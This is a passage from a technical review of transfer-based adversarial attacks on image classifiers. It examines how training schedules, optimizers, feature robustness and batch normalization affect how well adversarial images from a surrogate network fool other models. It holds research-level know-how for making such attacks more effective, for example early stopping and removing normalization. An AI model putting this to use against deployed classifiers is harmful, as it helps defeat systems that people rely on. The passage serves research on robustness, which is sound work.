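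This effect is separate from the peak. It appears between two barely trained networks within a handful of updates, whereas the peak on CIFAR-10 comes after about 20,000 updates and is measured by attacking a finished network. BenShmuel also reports any angle above 90° as its difference from 180°, so opposite directions count as aligned, even though an image that follows the opposite of the target's adversarial direction would be less likely to fool it.

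### Starting rate and batch size

Miller and Vosoughi varied the training recipe of a ResNet18 surrogate on CIFAR-10, trying starting learning rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 (the default), 0.2 and 0.5. They attacked with MI-FGSM and averaged the post-attack accuracy over their target models. The best epoch fell between 30 and 35 or between 60 and 65, depending on the run, far earlier than the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

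To make a good surrogate, the learning rate has to fall after a period at a higher value, and a rate of 0.01 is not enough on its own. The default run uses 0.01 between its two cuts. The run that starts at 0.01 stays there for its first 30 epochs, but its best epoch also came after a cut.

Miller and Vosoughi varied only the starting rate, so these runs could not have shown whether the peak depends on the learning-rate cut or on the epoch number. The conclusion that it depends on the cut rests on the single-cut experiment. It is also unclear why some starting rates favoured the first cut and others the second. Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet results have the same ambiguity, except that the favoured cut depended on the target.

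Much lower starting rates may behave differently. Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 targets on CIFAR-10 at starting rates from 0.0001 to 0.4 and attacked them with adversarial images from an ensemble of ten normally trained surrogates. Targets that started at 0.008 or above kept at most 1% accuracy, while those that started at 0.0001 kept 48%. The median cosine similarity between the targets' loss gradients and those of a surrogate trained at 0.1 was about 0.25 for high starting rates and approached zero as the rate fell.

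Gradient similarity is symmetric, so a surrogate trained at a very low rate from the start should match an ordinary target as badly as an ordinary surrogate matches a low-rate target. This is an inference, since Zimmer and Karame varied only the target. If it is right, it explains why a low rate helps only after a long stretch at a high one, and why cutting the rate at epoch 25 gave a smaller peak. Miller and Vosoughi's lowest starting rate, 0.01, is still in the range where Zimmer and Karame's targets had almost no resistance.

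The batch size changes how many updates the network receives before the learning-rate cut. With 50,000 training images, an epoch takes about 1,560 updates at a batch size of 32 and about 98 at a batch size of 512. By epoch 30, the surrogate trained with the smaller batches has had about 47,000 updates and the other fewer than 3,000. In Miller and Vosoughi's runs, intermediate epochs kept their advantage at both extremes, and the curves for different batch sizes were closer together than those for different starting rates. The effect persisted despite a sixteenfold difference in the number of updates, which is further evidence that the amount of training does not explain it.

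### Other optimizers

Removing momentum from SGD left the effect in place. With Adam it was much weaker. Miller and Vosoughi suggest that optimizers with a separate learning rate for each weight don't show the effect strongly. To see what this could mean, it helps to compare the two update rules. SGD without momentum moves a weight by $\eta$ times its gradient. Adam moves it by

$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat s + \delta}},$$

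where $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\hat s$ is a running average of their squares and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that one weight has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. SGD at a rate of 0.1 moves the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.0001. Adam at a rate of 0.001 moves both by about 0.001, because the division cancels the size of the gradient.

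Adam still has a global rate $\eta$, though, and dividing it by ten makes every step ten times smaller, as it does with SGD. The per-weight scaling could still make the phases before and after the cut less distinct, because each weight's effective rate $\eta/\sqrt{\hat s + \delta}$ changes throughout training as its gradients grow or shrink. Miller and Vosoughi offer their explanation only as a suggestion and did not test it on Adam. Their follow-up experiments used cyclic learning rates with SGD, which bear on the role of the global rate but not on Adam's per-weight scaling.

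Their definition of "fully trained" may also account for some of the weak result. If the Adam run kept the usual learning-rate cuts at epochs 30 and 60, it was fully trained at epoch 27, before any cut. Every checkpoint after a cut would then count as overtrained, even if it transferred well. Their supplement doesn't give the learning rate or schedule of the Adam run, so it is hard to know how much this matters. Adam runs with the cut at different epochs, like Gubri and colleagues' SGD runs, would test this directly.

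The choice of optimizer also affects transfer at the end of training. *TREND* (2020), a study of how to build ensembles that resist transfer attacks, found on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that adversarial images computed on SGD-trained networks transferred well to Adam-trained ones, but not the reverse. Miller and Vosoughi's Adam surrogate attacked SGD-trained targets, which is the unfavourable direction. This would lower its whole curve but would not explain why the curve has so little of a peak.

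*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how Adam and SGD differ, might bear on the question. It studies SGD's tendency to find simple solutions and proves that, for small two-layer networks on synthetic data, gradient descent learns a straight decision boundary where a bent one would be better, while a simplified version of Adam learns the bent one.

They also trained a ResNet-18 with Adam and with SGD on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the correct class, and the digit, which is easier to learn, agreed with it 95% of the time. After they refit only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy on the group of images where the network did worst was 85% for Adam and 71% for SGD, so the Adam-trained network had learned more about the vehicles.

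Miller and Vosoughi argue that a good surrogate has a simple decision boundary that captures what all networks learn about the data. If SGD learns simple patterns first and complicated ones later, stopping it early would give such a surrogate. Adam learns complicated patterns more readily, so an Adam run might not have a simple phase to stop in. This connection to surrogates is an inference, since Vasudeva and colleagues ran no transfer attacks and mostly compared finished networks.

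Even if the connection holds, it can't explain when transferability peaks. A gradual move from simple to complicated patterns would also happen at a constant learning rate, so transferability would decline there too, but Gubri and colleagues' constant-rate surrogate showed no such decline. Adam's weaker preference for simple solutions could at most explain why its surrogates differ from SGD's overall.

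The decline after the cut also depends on the optimizer. Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates on the same step schedule with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. When they made SAM search an unusually large neighbourhood, transferability was highest at the end of training, so an attacker using that optimizer has no reason to stop early.

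### Cyclic, cosine and warm-up schedules

On the cyclic schedule that Miller and Vosoughi tried, transferability rose and fell with the learning rate. They propose that after the rate drops, the network first settles into a better region of the loss surface, which improves its adversarial images, and then overfits to that region, which makes them worse. If so, raising the rate would move the network out of the region, and lowering it again could bring another improvement. They don't measure how long transferability lags behind the rate.

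A cosine schedule, which many current training recipes use, lowers the rate smoothly over the whole run:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

where $\eta_0$ is the starting rate, $t$ the current epoch and $T$ the total number of epochs. The rate falls to half its starting value halfway through training and to a tenth of it after about 80%. In a run of 200 epochs, it therefore takes 159 epochs to fall by the factor that step decay covers in one update.

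Existing results allow two predictions for a surrogate trained with smooth cosine decay. If a surrogate becomes good because the rate has fallen far enough below its earlier level, transferability should peak somewhere in the last quarter or so of training. If the fall has to be abrupt, there may be no distinct peak. Zimmer and Karame trained their CIFAR-10 networks on a cosine schedule, but they used them as targets and attacked only the final versions. Neither Miller and Vosoughi nor Gubri and colleagues tracked a single surrogate's transferability through one smooth cosine decay. Unlike with step decay, an attacker using a cosine recipe can't identify the best epoch from the schedule alone.

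The runs also don't isolate the effect of warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from near zero over the first epochs to make the start of training more stable. The smaller peak after the cut at epoch 25 suggests that the surrogate needs enough training at a high rate before the cut. A long warm-up would use up some of that time, so the earliest useful cut might come later.

The effect of the cut's size is also untested, because every step schedule in these studies divided the learning rate by ten. Runs with a single cut at epoch 50, by factors of two, five, ten and a hundred, would show how large a cut is needed to produce the peak. Changing the batch size during training could help explain why the cut matters. Zimmer and Karame cite earlier work in which the ratio of learning rate to batch size influences how sharp a solution SGD reaches. If that ratio causes the peak, multiplying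 the batch size by ten at epoch 50 without changing the learning rate should also produce one.

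## The explanation from robust and non-robust features

The single-cut runs by Gubri and colleagues tie both the rise and the later decline in transferability to the learning-rate cut, but they do not show what changes in the surrogate during the decline. The usual explanation, which dates from 2020 and 2021, is that a network first learns patterns that withstand small changes to an image (robust features) and later adds brittle ones (non-robust features). Stopping early would then give a surrogate with fewer brittle patterns, whose adversarial images fool more targets.

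### What makes a feature robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define the two kinds of pattern in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In a problem with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it is. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the correct class:

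$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, for example those that change no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ well above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can manipulate it to mislead the classifier.

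Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation limit $\epsilon$. For a linear feature $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, the worst perturbation moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the correlation, which falls from $\rho$ to $\rho - \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if every weight has size 0.01, $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is 30.72. A correlation of 0.3 then falls to 0.18 at $\epsilon = 1/255$ and to −0.18 at $\epsilon = 4/255$, so the feature is robust at the first limit but not at the second. An attacker with a larger limit than the one in the definition can therefore exploit features classed as robust.

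Ordinary training uses any useful feature, robust or not, to lower the loss. Ilyas and colleagues built four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set to separate the two kinds, and most later tests of the explanation reuse them.

| Set | How they made each image | Label | What predicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D_R$ | start from a random image and change it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responds as it does to a training image $x$ | class of $x$ | mainly robust features |
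| $D_{NR}$ | the same, with an ordinary network | class of $x$ | the features an ordinary network uses |
| $D_{rand}$ | add a small adversarial perturbation towards a random class $t$ | $t$ | almost only non-robust features |
| $D_{det}$ | the same, but the true class determines $t$ | $t$ | non-robust features of $t$ and robust features of the true class |

The labels in $D_{rand}$ and $D_{det}$ look wrong to a person. Even so, a network trained on $D_{rand}$ classified 63.3% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and one trained on $D_{det}$ classified 43.7% correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. Non-robust features therefore carry information about the class.

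Ilyas and colleagues also argue that adversarial images transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. To support this, they trained five architectures on a $D_{det}$ set built with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from that set, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled normally trained networks of the same architecture.

### The evidence that robust features come first

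The idea that shared non-robust features make adversarial images transfer fits poorly with early stopping, because a checkpoint with fewer of these features should be a worse surrogate. Benz and colleagues argue that robust features transfer even better. Their evidence comes from adversarially trained networks, which rely mainly on robust features. On ImageNet, I-FGSM images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an Inception-v3 96.5% of the time, compared with 34.2% for images from an ordinary ResNet-50. If networks also learn robust features first, an early checkpoint should have some of the same advantage.

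To follow the balance of features during training, they use local input gradient similarity (LIGS), the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a slightly disturbed copy:

$$\mathrm{LIGS} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\ \nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x l(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x l(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x l(x,y)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x l(x+\nu,y)\rVert}\right].$$

Here $l$ is the loss and $\nu$ is noise, by default Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. A LIGS of 1 means the gradient has the same direction everywhere near the image. Benz and colleagues use LIGS as a proxy for the ratio of robust to non-robust features, because earlier work had linked robustness to a nearly linear loss.

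In a ResNet18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, LIGS fell as training went on, while in an adversarially trained one it stayed close to 1. The decline also appeared when uniform noise or FGSM or PGD perturbations replaced the Gaussian noise. Rewarding a high LIGS during training made the network much more robust and barely changed its accuracy on clean images, so the measure captures something that matters for robustness.

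LIGS is still indirect evidence about features, because it measures how fast the gradient turns near an image and not which patterns the network uses. A falling LIGS is equally consistent with the feature explanation and with the rival account in which the surrogate's loss becomes more curved. A network can also have a high LIGS without having learned anything useful. When Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on $D_{rand}$, its accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing for about 25 epochs while its LIGS rose, and LIGS dropped quickly once the network began to learn. They interpret this as a phase of learning robust but hardly useful features. The result also means that a high LIGS early in an ordinary run could partly reflect how little the network has learned.

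Their conflicting-label experiment avoids this problem by examining the network's predictions. They started from images in $D_R$ whose robust features belonged to class $t+1$ and added a small adversarial perturbation to give each one the non-robust features of class $t$. Because the offset between the two classes is the same for every image, a network can fit the training labels with either kind of feature, and we can tell from its predictions which kind it relies on. They trained ResNet18s on these images for 150 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 50 and 100.

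One network had batch normalization, which rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current training batch. Its accuracy on the robust labels rose steeply in the first few epochs, peaked at around 80% and then collapsed. Its accuracy on the non-robust labels climbed slowly and eventually overtook its accuracy on the robust ones. The network without batch normalization used only the robust features throughout. $D_{det}$ gave similar results, but Benz and colleagues preferred to start from $D_R$ because the starting images for $D_{det}$ are ordinary ones that have non-robust features of their own.

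This is the clearest evidence for the order, at least for networks with batch normalization, but it may not carry over to surrogates trained on ordinary data. In ordinary data both kinds of feature indicate the same class, so a network that learns the brittle ones needn't lose the robust ones, and the collapse may occur only with conflicting labels. Like SGD's bias toward simple patterns, the order also can't explain by itself when transferability peaks, because it predicts a decline at a constant learning rate too.

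Benz and colleagues confirmed the practical prediction. Transfer from a ResNet18 to five other CIFAR-10 networks improved sharply in the early epochs and then declined gradually, and they saw a similar pattern on ImageNet. But LIGS and transferability could decline together without one causing the other.

Two other papers from 2021 qualify the claim. In one of them, *SGD on Neural Networks learns Robust Features before Non-Robust*, Nitin describes two pathways that training can take, depending on the hyperparameters. On the first, the network learns predictive robust features and then predictive non-robust ones. On the second, it never learns the predictive non-robust features and quickly overfits the training images. If the explanation is right, early stopping should help much less on the second pathway, because the network doesn't learn non-robust features late in training that would make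 it a worse surrogate. Comparing checkpoints along both pathways would test this.

In *Early Stop And Adversarial Training Yield Better Surrogate Model*, Chaoning Zhang, Benz, Kweon and others try to reconcile the claim that non-robust features harm transferability with Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which such features explain why adversarial images transfer. They propose that only "very non-robust features", the most brittle ones, harm transferability, and that late training adds them. Moderately brittle features can still explain transfer. Their remedy is light adversarial training, with perturbations small enough to remove mainly the most brittle features.

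Gubri and colleagues' comparison of surrogates allows a rough check. It includes slight adversarial training, a similar method that Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon proposed in 2021. The success rates are averages over ten target models, with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Surrogate (ResNet-50) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained (last epoch) | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| Early-stopped | 70.2% | 20.0% |
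| Slight adversarial training | 62.5% | 49.7% |

Surrogates given slight adversarial training transfer better than the fully trained surrogate on both datasets, as one would expect if the most brittle features harm transfer. But on CIFAR-10 the improvement is less than half of that from early stopping. Either the tiny perturbations left some of the harmful features in place, or early stopping also helps in some other way. The ImageNet result doesn't isolate the effect of features either, because adversarial training also flattens the loss.

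### A test with separated features

Gubri and colleagues tested the order of learning more directly. They used transferability to measure how similar two networks' features are, reasoning that adversarial images transfer better between networks that have learned similar features. If training moves a network from robust to non-robust features, transfer involving robust features should decline after the early epochs while transfer involving non-robust features rises, so the two curves should cross.

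The first experiment varied the surrogate's training data, with one ResNet-50 trained on $D_R$ and another on $D_{NR}$. Adversarial images were computed on each surrogate from ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and used to attack ten targets trained on the original dataset. For both surrogates, as for one trained on the original images, transferability peaked around epochs 50 and 100, just after the learning-rate cuts, and declined afterwards. The pattern held for all ten targets, and the results are averaged over three training runs.

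They then kept an ordinary surrogate and varied the target, using four ResNet-50s trained on $D_R$, $D_{NR}$, $D_{rand}$ and $D_{det}$. These networks differ greatly in how easy they are to fool, so they set the perturbation limit to 16/255 for the $D_R$ target, 2/255 for $D_{NR}$ and 1/255 for the other two. The same surrogate epoch worked best against all four targets.

| Surrogate's training data | Target's training data | Expected after the early epochs | Observed |
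|---|---|---|---|
| $D_R$ | original | decline | peaks after the cuts, then decline |
| $D_{NR}$ | original | rise | peaks after the cuts, then decline |
| original | $D_R$ | decline | early checkpoint best |
| original | $D_{NR}$, $D_{rand}$, $D_{det}$ | rise | early checkpoint best |

They conclude that an early checkpoint resembles both kinds of network more closely than the finished one, and that something unrelated to the balance of features makes late surrogates worse.

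The results for the $D_{NR}$ surrogate are weak evidence because, as Benz and colleagues point out, this set contains both robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues placed no limit on how far an image could change when they built it, so robust features of the labelled class could enter too. In Benz and colleagues' runs, a network trained on $D_{NR}$ had a LIGS between those of networks trained on $D_R$ and $D_{rand}$, as one would expect from a mixture. A surrogate trained on $D_{NR}$ could therefore learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, in which case the feature explanation would predict the peak and decline that Gubri and colleagues observed.

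A surrogate trained on $D_{rand}$ would be a better test. Gubri and colleagues left out surrogates trained on $D_{rand}$ and $D_{det}$ because training was unstable, and they had to halve the starting learning rate to 0.05 even for $D_{NR}$. But Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on $D_{rand}$, with batch normalization and a starting learning rate of 0.01, so the experiment looks feasible.

The $D_R$ surrogate is more of a problem for the feature explanation. Its training images contain few brittle features that could displace the robust ones, so the explanation gives little reason to expect the surrogate to get worse, yet it did. However, the images are not entirely free of brittle features, because Ilyas and colleagues assume that changing an image to match one group of features leaves the others unchanged, and they could only approximate this.

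The experiments with different targets are the strongest part of the test. With a limit of 1/255, an attack can do little to robust features, so it must fool the $D_{rand}$ target mainly through non-robust ones. The early checkpoint was the best surrogate even for this target. It must therefore already contain non-robust features that other networks share, and the attack must be able to use them better than those of the finished surrogate. This contradicts the simple claim that the finished surrogate is the better match for non-robust features. Training targets on $D_{det}$ isolates non-robust features less well than training them on $D_{rand}$, because the robust features in $D_{det}$ also predict the labels and a network can learn them.

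The test is informative about what the surrogate learned only if transferability measures how similar the models' features are. An adversarial image can transfer poorly because the surrogate uses different features, or because the attack has climbed a peak in the loss that only the surrogate has. If training adds brittle features but the loss also becomes rougher after the cut, the roughness would lower transfer to every target, and the curves could fall together even though the mix of features was changing. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that a change in features is the main cause of the decline, but it doesn't rule out such a change.

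The two kinds of feature may also overlap too much for any dataset to separate them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that a classifier for which only non-robust features are useful does much better than chance on test images in which only robust features are useful. It concludes that the two kinds are closely entangled and rely on the same underlying patterns. If so, a surrogate that improves at attacking one kind of target should tend to improve at attacking the other, whichever kind of feature it learned first. Parallel curves would then be less surprising.

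This test does not address the proposal about very non-robust features. If the most brittle features are learned late and are specific to each network, they would make a late surrogate worse against every target, which is what Gubri and colleagues found. Their datasets separate robust from non-robust features but do not divide them further by how brittle they are. One could test the proposal by building training sets with adversarial perturbations of several sizes, training a target on each, and checking whether transferability drops more between the early and finished surrogates for some targets than for others.

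### Theories of which features come first

Theoretical work disagrees about the order too. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, support the view that robust features come first. They study extremely wide networks trained at a very small learning rate. In this limit a fixed matrix, the neural tangent kernel, governs training. Its entries describe how far an update on one training image changes the output for another. The network learns the part of the labels that lies along each of the matrix's eigenvectors at its own speed, and after time $t$ it has learned the fraction

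$$1 - e^{-\eta\lambda_i t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalue. When a component with an eigenvalue of 100 is 99% complete, one with an eigenvalue of 1 is only 4.5% complete. Tsilivis and Kempe treat each component as a feature and find that the robust ones tend to have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. The features looked much the same across seven kernel architectures when they separated cars from planes.

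Li and Li (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. They model an image as a row of patches. A few patches contain a strong robust feature of size $\alpha$, and many contain a weak non-robust feature of size $\beta$. They train a two-layer convolutional network on such images by gradient descent and track how strongly its filters respond to the robust feature ($A$) and to the non-robust one ($B$). Early in training, when both are small, they grow by

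$$\Delta A \propto A^{q-1}\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha^q, \qquad \Delta B \propto B^{q-1}\sum_{\text{non-robust patches}}\beta^q,$$

where $q$ is a constant of at least 3 that describes how the network's activation function bends near zero. From similar starting values, the feature with the larger sum wins. In their simulation each image had one robust patch with $\alpha = 2$ and fifteen non-robust patches with $\beta = 1$, and $q$ was 3. The sums are 8 and 15, so the non-robust feature pulls ahead. By the time the network has learned it, the training loss is nearly zero and little pressure remains to learn the robust one.

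The result follows from the assumption that the non-robust features are dense enough. With seven non-robust patches instead of fifteen, the sums would be 8 and 7, and the robust feature would grow faster. Li and Li also found that ordinary training mainly learned non-robust features on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured this on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's inner features, much as Ilyas and colleagues built $D_{NR}$, so Benz and colleagues' objection applies, and some of the features counted as non-robust may be robust.

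The sharpest conflict is between Li and Li's two-layer network, which learns the non-robust features, and Benz and colleagues' ResNet18, which did not learn them, although neither network has batch normalization. One possible reason is that Benz and colleagues added the non-robust features as small perturbations, which may be fainter or rarer than the dense features that Li and Li assume. The networks also differ greatly in depth. The kernel results do not resolve the conflict, since ordinary networks trained at a high learning rate leave the regime that Tsilivis and Kempe analyse. Both theories assume a small learning rate and include no learning-rate cut, so neither predicts a transferability peak after one.

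The most recent evidence for early robustness concerns natural corruptions such as noise and blur. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared a ResNet-18's internal responses to clean and corrupted images throughout training. In the first layers, the two sets of responses were most similar early in training and then diverged, while in the deeper layers their similarity did not decline steadily. They also froze the first layers at different epochs and retrained the rest of the network. Freezing these layers early led to a smoother loss surface under perturbation than freezing them late, which suggests that the feature explanation and the geometric one may partly describe the same change.

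Preserving the early layers also made the finished network more accurate on corrupted images. A normally trained ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of the images in ImageNet-C correctly. Freezing its first layers early in training raised this to 42.5%, and resetting them to an earlier state later in training raised it to 43.1%. Yang and colleagues ran no transfer attacks, and a network can withstand blur and still be easy to fool with an adversarial image. But their method could be used to test surrogates directly, by freezing the first layers at an early epoch, training the rest to the end, and measuring how much of the early checkpoint's transferability survives.

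## Batch normalization in the surrogate

In the conflicting-label experiment, only the network with batch normalization learned the non-robust features. If those features make a surrogate worse, adversarial examples from a surrogate without the layer should transfer better. Benz and colleagues found that they do, by a wide margin. But they compared fully trained networks, so the result doesn't show whether normalization contributes to the decline in transferability late in training.

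### What the layer computes

A batch normalization layer puts the activations of each neuron on a common scale. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe the calculation for a batch of $B$ images that produce the activations $h_1, \dots, h_B$ in one neuron:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i (h_i-\mu)^2, \qquad \tilde h_i = \gamma\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}} + \beta.$$

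The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its other weights, and the small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. Suppose four images produce the activations 1, 3, 5 and 7. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the outputs are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the fourth activation changes to 11, the first output becomes about −1.07, even though the first image has not changed. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch.

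A deployed classifier may receive one image at a time, so the layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance and updates them after every training batch:

$$\mu_R \leftarrow (1-m)\,\mu_R + m\,\mu.$$

The constant $m$ is often 0.1. *DisCoPatch* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, explains that in evaluation mode the stored values stay fixed and replace those of the batch.

An attacker normally computes adversarial images in evaluation mode, so that each one depends only on its own original. In this mode, batch normalization multiplies each activation by a constant and adds another, and both constants could be folded into the previous layer's weights. A surrogate with batch normalization is therefore the same kind of function as one without it. If adversarial images from one transfer better, the difference must come from the weights that training produced.

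### Transfer with and without the layer

Benz and colleagues attacked six ImageNet targets with adversarial examples made on a ResNet50 with batch normalization and on one without it. Under I-FGSM, the average success rate was 74.2% with batch normalization and 90.3% without it. But one of the six targets is a ResNet50, which the normalized surrogate fooled 100% of the time under every attack, so the 74.2% almost certainly includes the surrogate attacking itself. In the corresponding CIFAR-10 results, an asterisk marks the 100% that a normalized VGG16 scores against VGG16, but the ImageNet results have no such mark.

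Without the ResNet50 column, the averages are 69.1% and 88.7%, so the gap grows from about 16 points to almost 20. The table gives averages for both ImageNet surrogates, excluding the target that shares the surrogate's architecture. DI-FGSM randomly resizes the image at each step, and TI-FGSM smooths the gradient so the attack depends less on exact pixel positions.

| Attack | ResNet50 with | ResNet50 without | VGG19 with | VGG19 without |
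|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 69.1% | 88.7% | 41.6% | 57.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 79.4% | 90.9% | 55.4% | 68.0% |
| DI-FGSM | 89.4% | 96.4% | 56.8% | 66.3% |
| TI-FGSM | 72.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% | 63.2% |

The surrogate without batch normalization is better in every pair. The largest gain is against Inception-v3, where removing batch normalization from the ResNet50 more than doubled the I-FGSM success rate, to 72.1%.

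On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from a ResNet18 surrogate had an average success rate of 71.4% across six target models with batch normalization in the surrogate and 89.6% without it. None of the targets is a ResNet18, so these averages need no correction. Without batch normalization, the success rate was above 98% on five of the targets. On the sixth, an AlexNet (an older and much simpler convolutional network), it was 24.7% with batch normalization and 41.5% without it.

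Removing batch normalization lowers accuracy on clean images. The ImageNet ResNet50 fell from 76.54% to 71.60%, and the VGG19 from 74.24% to 72.38%. An attacker can accept this because a surrogate only has to supply useful gradients. But an early checkpoint is also less accurate than the finished network, so the two kinds of surrogate might transfer well for the same reason. The drop in accuracy is at least a poor predictor of the gain in attack success. The VGG19 lost less than two points and gained 16 points of I-FGSM success, while the ResNet50 lost about five and gained almost 20.

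Galloway and colleagues had run a smaller transfer test in 2019 with public VGG networks for ImageNet, and their results suggest that the target's normalization matters too. They computed adversarial images on VGG-11 with and without batch normalization, then attacked the deeper VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19. When the targets had no batch normalization, images from the unnormalized VGG-11 lowered accuracy by 16.5 to 20.4 points more than images from the normalized one. When the targets had it, the advantage was only 2.1 to 4.9 points. Benz and colleagues' larger gains came against targets such as ResNet152, DenseNet121 and Inception-v3, which normally include batch normalization. The small advantage in the VGG test may therefore be particular to the VGG family or to the weaker attack.

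### Why the layer might make a surrogate worse

Benz and colleagues attribute the difference to non-robust features. They varied network width and depth, activation functions, weight decay, initial learning rate and optimizer, and found that only normalization strongly affected local input gradient similarity, their proxy for robust features. A rougher loss would explain their one-step attack result equally well. Under FGSM at 4/255, a CIFAR-10 VGG16 kept 51.28% accuracy with batch normalization and 23.26% without it, but the normalized network was less robust to iterative attacks. With batch normalization, the gradient apparently changes direction along the step, and a single large step works well only if the direction stays the same.

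*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) attributes the extra adversarial vulnerability of batch-normalized networks to the layer's stored statistics. Adversarial images shift the activations that enter the layer, so the averages from training no longer fit them. Replacing the stored statistics with those of the inference batch removed the extra vulnerability. This explanation concerns attacks on the normalized network itself, and it applies to surrogates only if the mismatch also distorts the gradients. An attacker could test this by crafting adversarial images from the same inputs with the surrogate in training mode and in evaluation mode, then comparing how well the two sets transfer.

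Adversarial training seems to cancel the effect of batch normalization, whatever its mechanism. In Benz and colleagues' experiments, batch normalization made no difference to robustness or gradient similarity when the networks trained only on adversarial images. An adversarially trained ResNet50 with batch normalization was a better surrogate than the ordinary ResNet50 without it under three of the four attacks. With I-FGSM, the adversarially trained network's average success rate against the five targets other than ResNet50 was 97.2%, compared with 88.7% for the ordinary one.

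### Instance, layer and group normalization

Other normalization layers compute their mean and variance from a single image. Instance normalization treats each channel separately, layer normalization uses all channels together, and group normalization divides the channels into groups. These layers need no stored averages and work the same way in training and at inference.

Benz and colleagues compared the white-box robustness of all of them. The robust accuracies below are for PGD with the Euclidean size of the change limited to 0.25.

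| Normalization | ImageNet ResNet50, clean | ImageNet ResNet50, robust | CIFAR-10 VGG16, clean | CIFAR-10 VGG16, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.60% | 28.00% | 91.89% | 34.02% |
| Batch | 76.54% | 19.50% | 93.70% | 28.61% |
| Instance | 67.97% | 13.65% | 90.73% | 13.44% |
| Layer | 71.08% | 17.38% | 92.51% | 28.92% |
| Group | 74.69% | 20.34% | 92.83% | 26.73% |

All four kinds of normalization lower both robustness and local input gradient similarity. The ImageNet ResNet50 with layer normalization has clean accuracy within about half a point of the unnormalized network's, so higher accuracy can't explain its lower robustness.

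These results are for attacks on the networks themselves. The transfer tables cover only batch normalization, so they don't show whether adversarial examples from a surrogate with layer or group normalization transfer as badly.

The closest evidence is another experiment in the supplement. Benz and colleagues took five VGG16s, one without normalization and one each with batch, layer, group and instance normalization. They used each network to alter images until its last hidden layer responded as it does to an image of a different class, then tested whether the other four also assigned the altered images to that class. This resembles a targeted transfer attack without a perturbation limit. On average, the other networks did so for 74% of the images made with the unnormalized network, 56% for layer and for group normalization, 52% for batch normalization and 37% for instance normalization.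 If ordinary transfer attacks follow the same order, removing normalization should help more than replacing one kind with another.

### Does an unnormalized surrogate also get worse late in training?

Benz and colleagues report an epoch curve that rises sharply and then declines gradually for a ResNet18, an architecture that normally includes batch normalization. Among the other CIFAR-10 networks whose training schedules appear in their supplement, most started at a learning rate of 0.01 and trained for 300 epochs with a tenfold cut at epoch 200, while the ResNet50s started at 0.1 and trained for 350 epochs with cuts at epochs 150 and 250. The supplement gives no schedule for the ResNet18, so it's unclear from the curve whether the decline began at a learning-rate cut.

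Nobody has published the same curve for a surrogate without normalization. Miller and Vosoughi, as well as Gubri and colleagues, also used surrogate architectures that normally include batch normalization. Benz and colleagues treat removing batch normalization and stopping early as separate techniques and do not report a surrogate that combines them.

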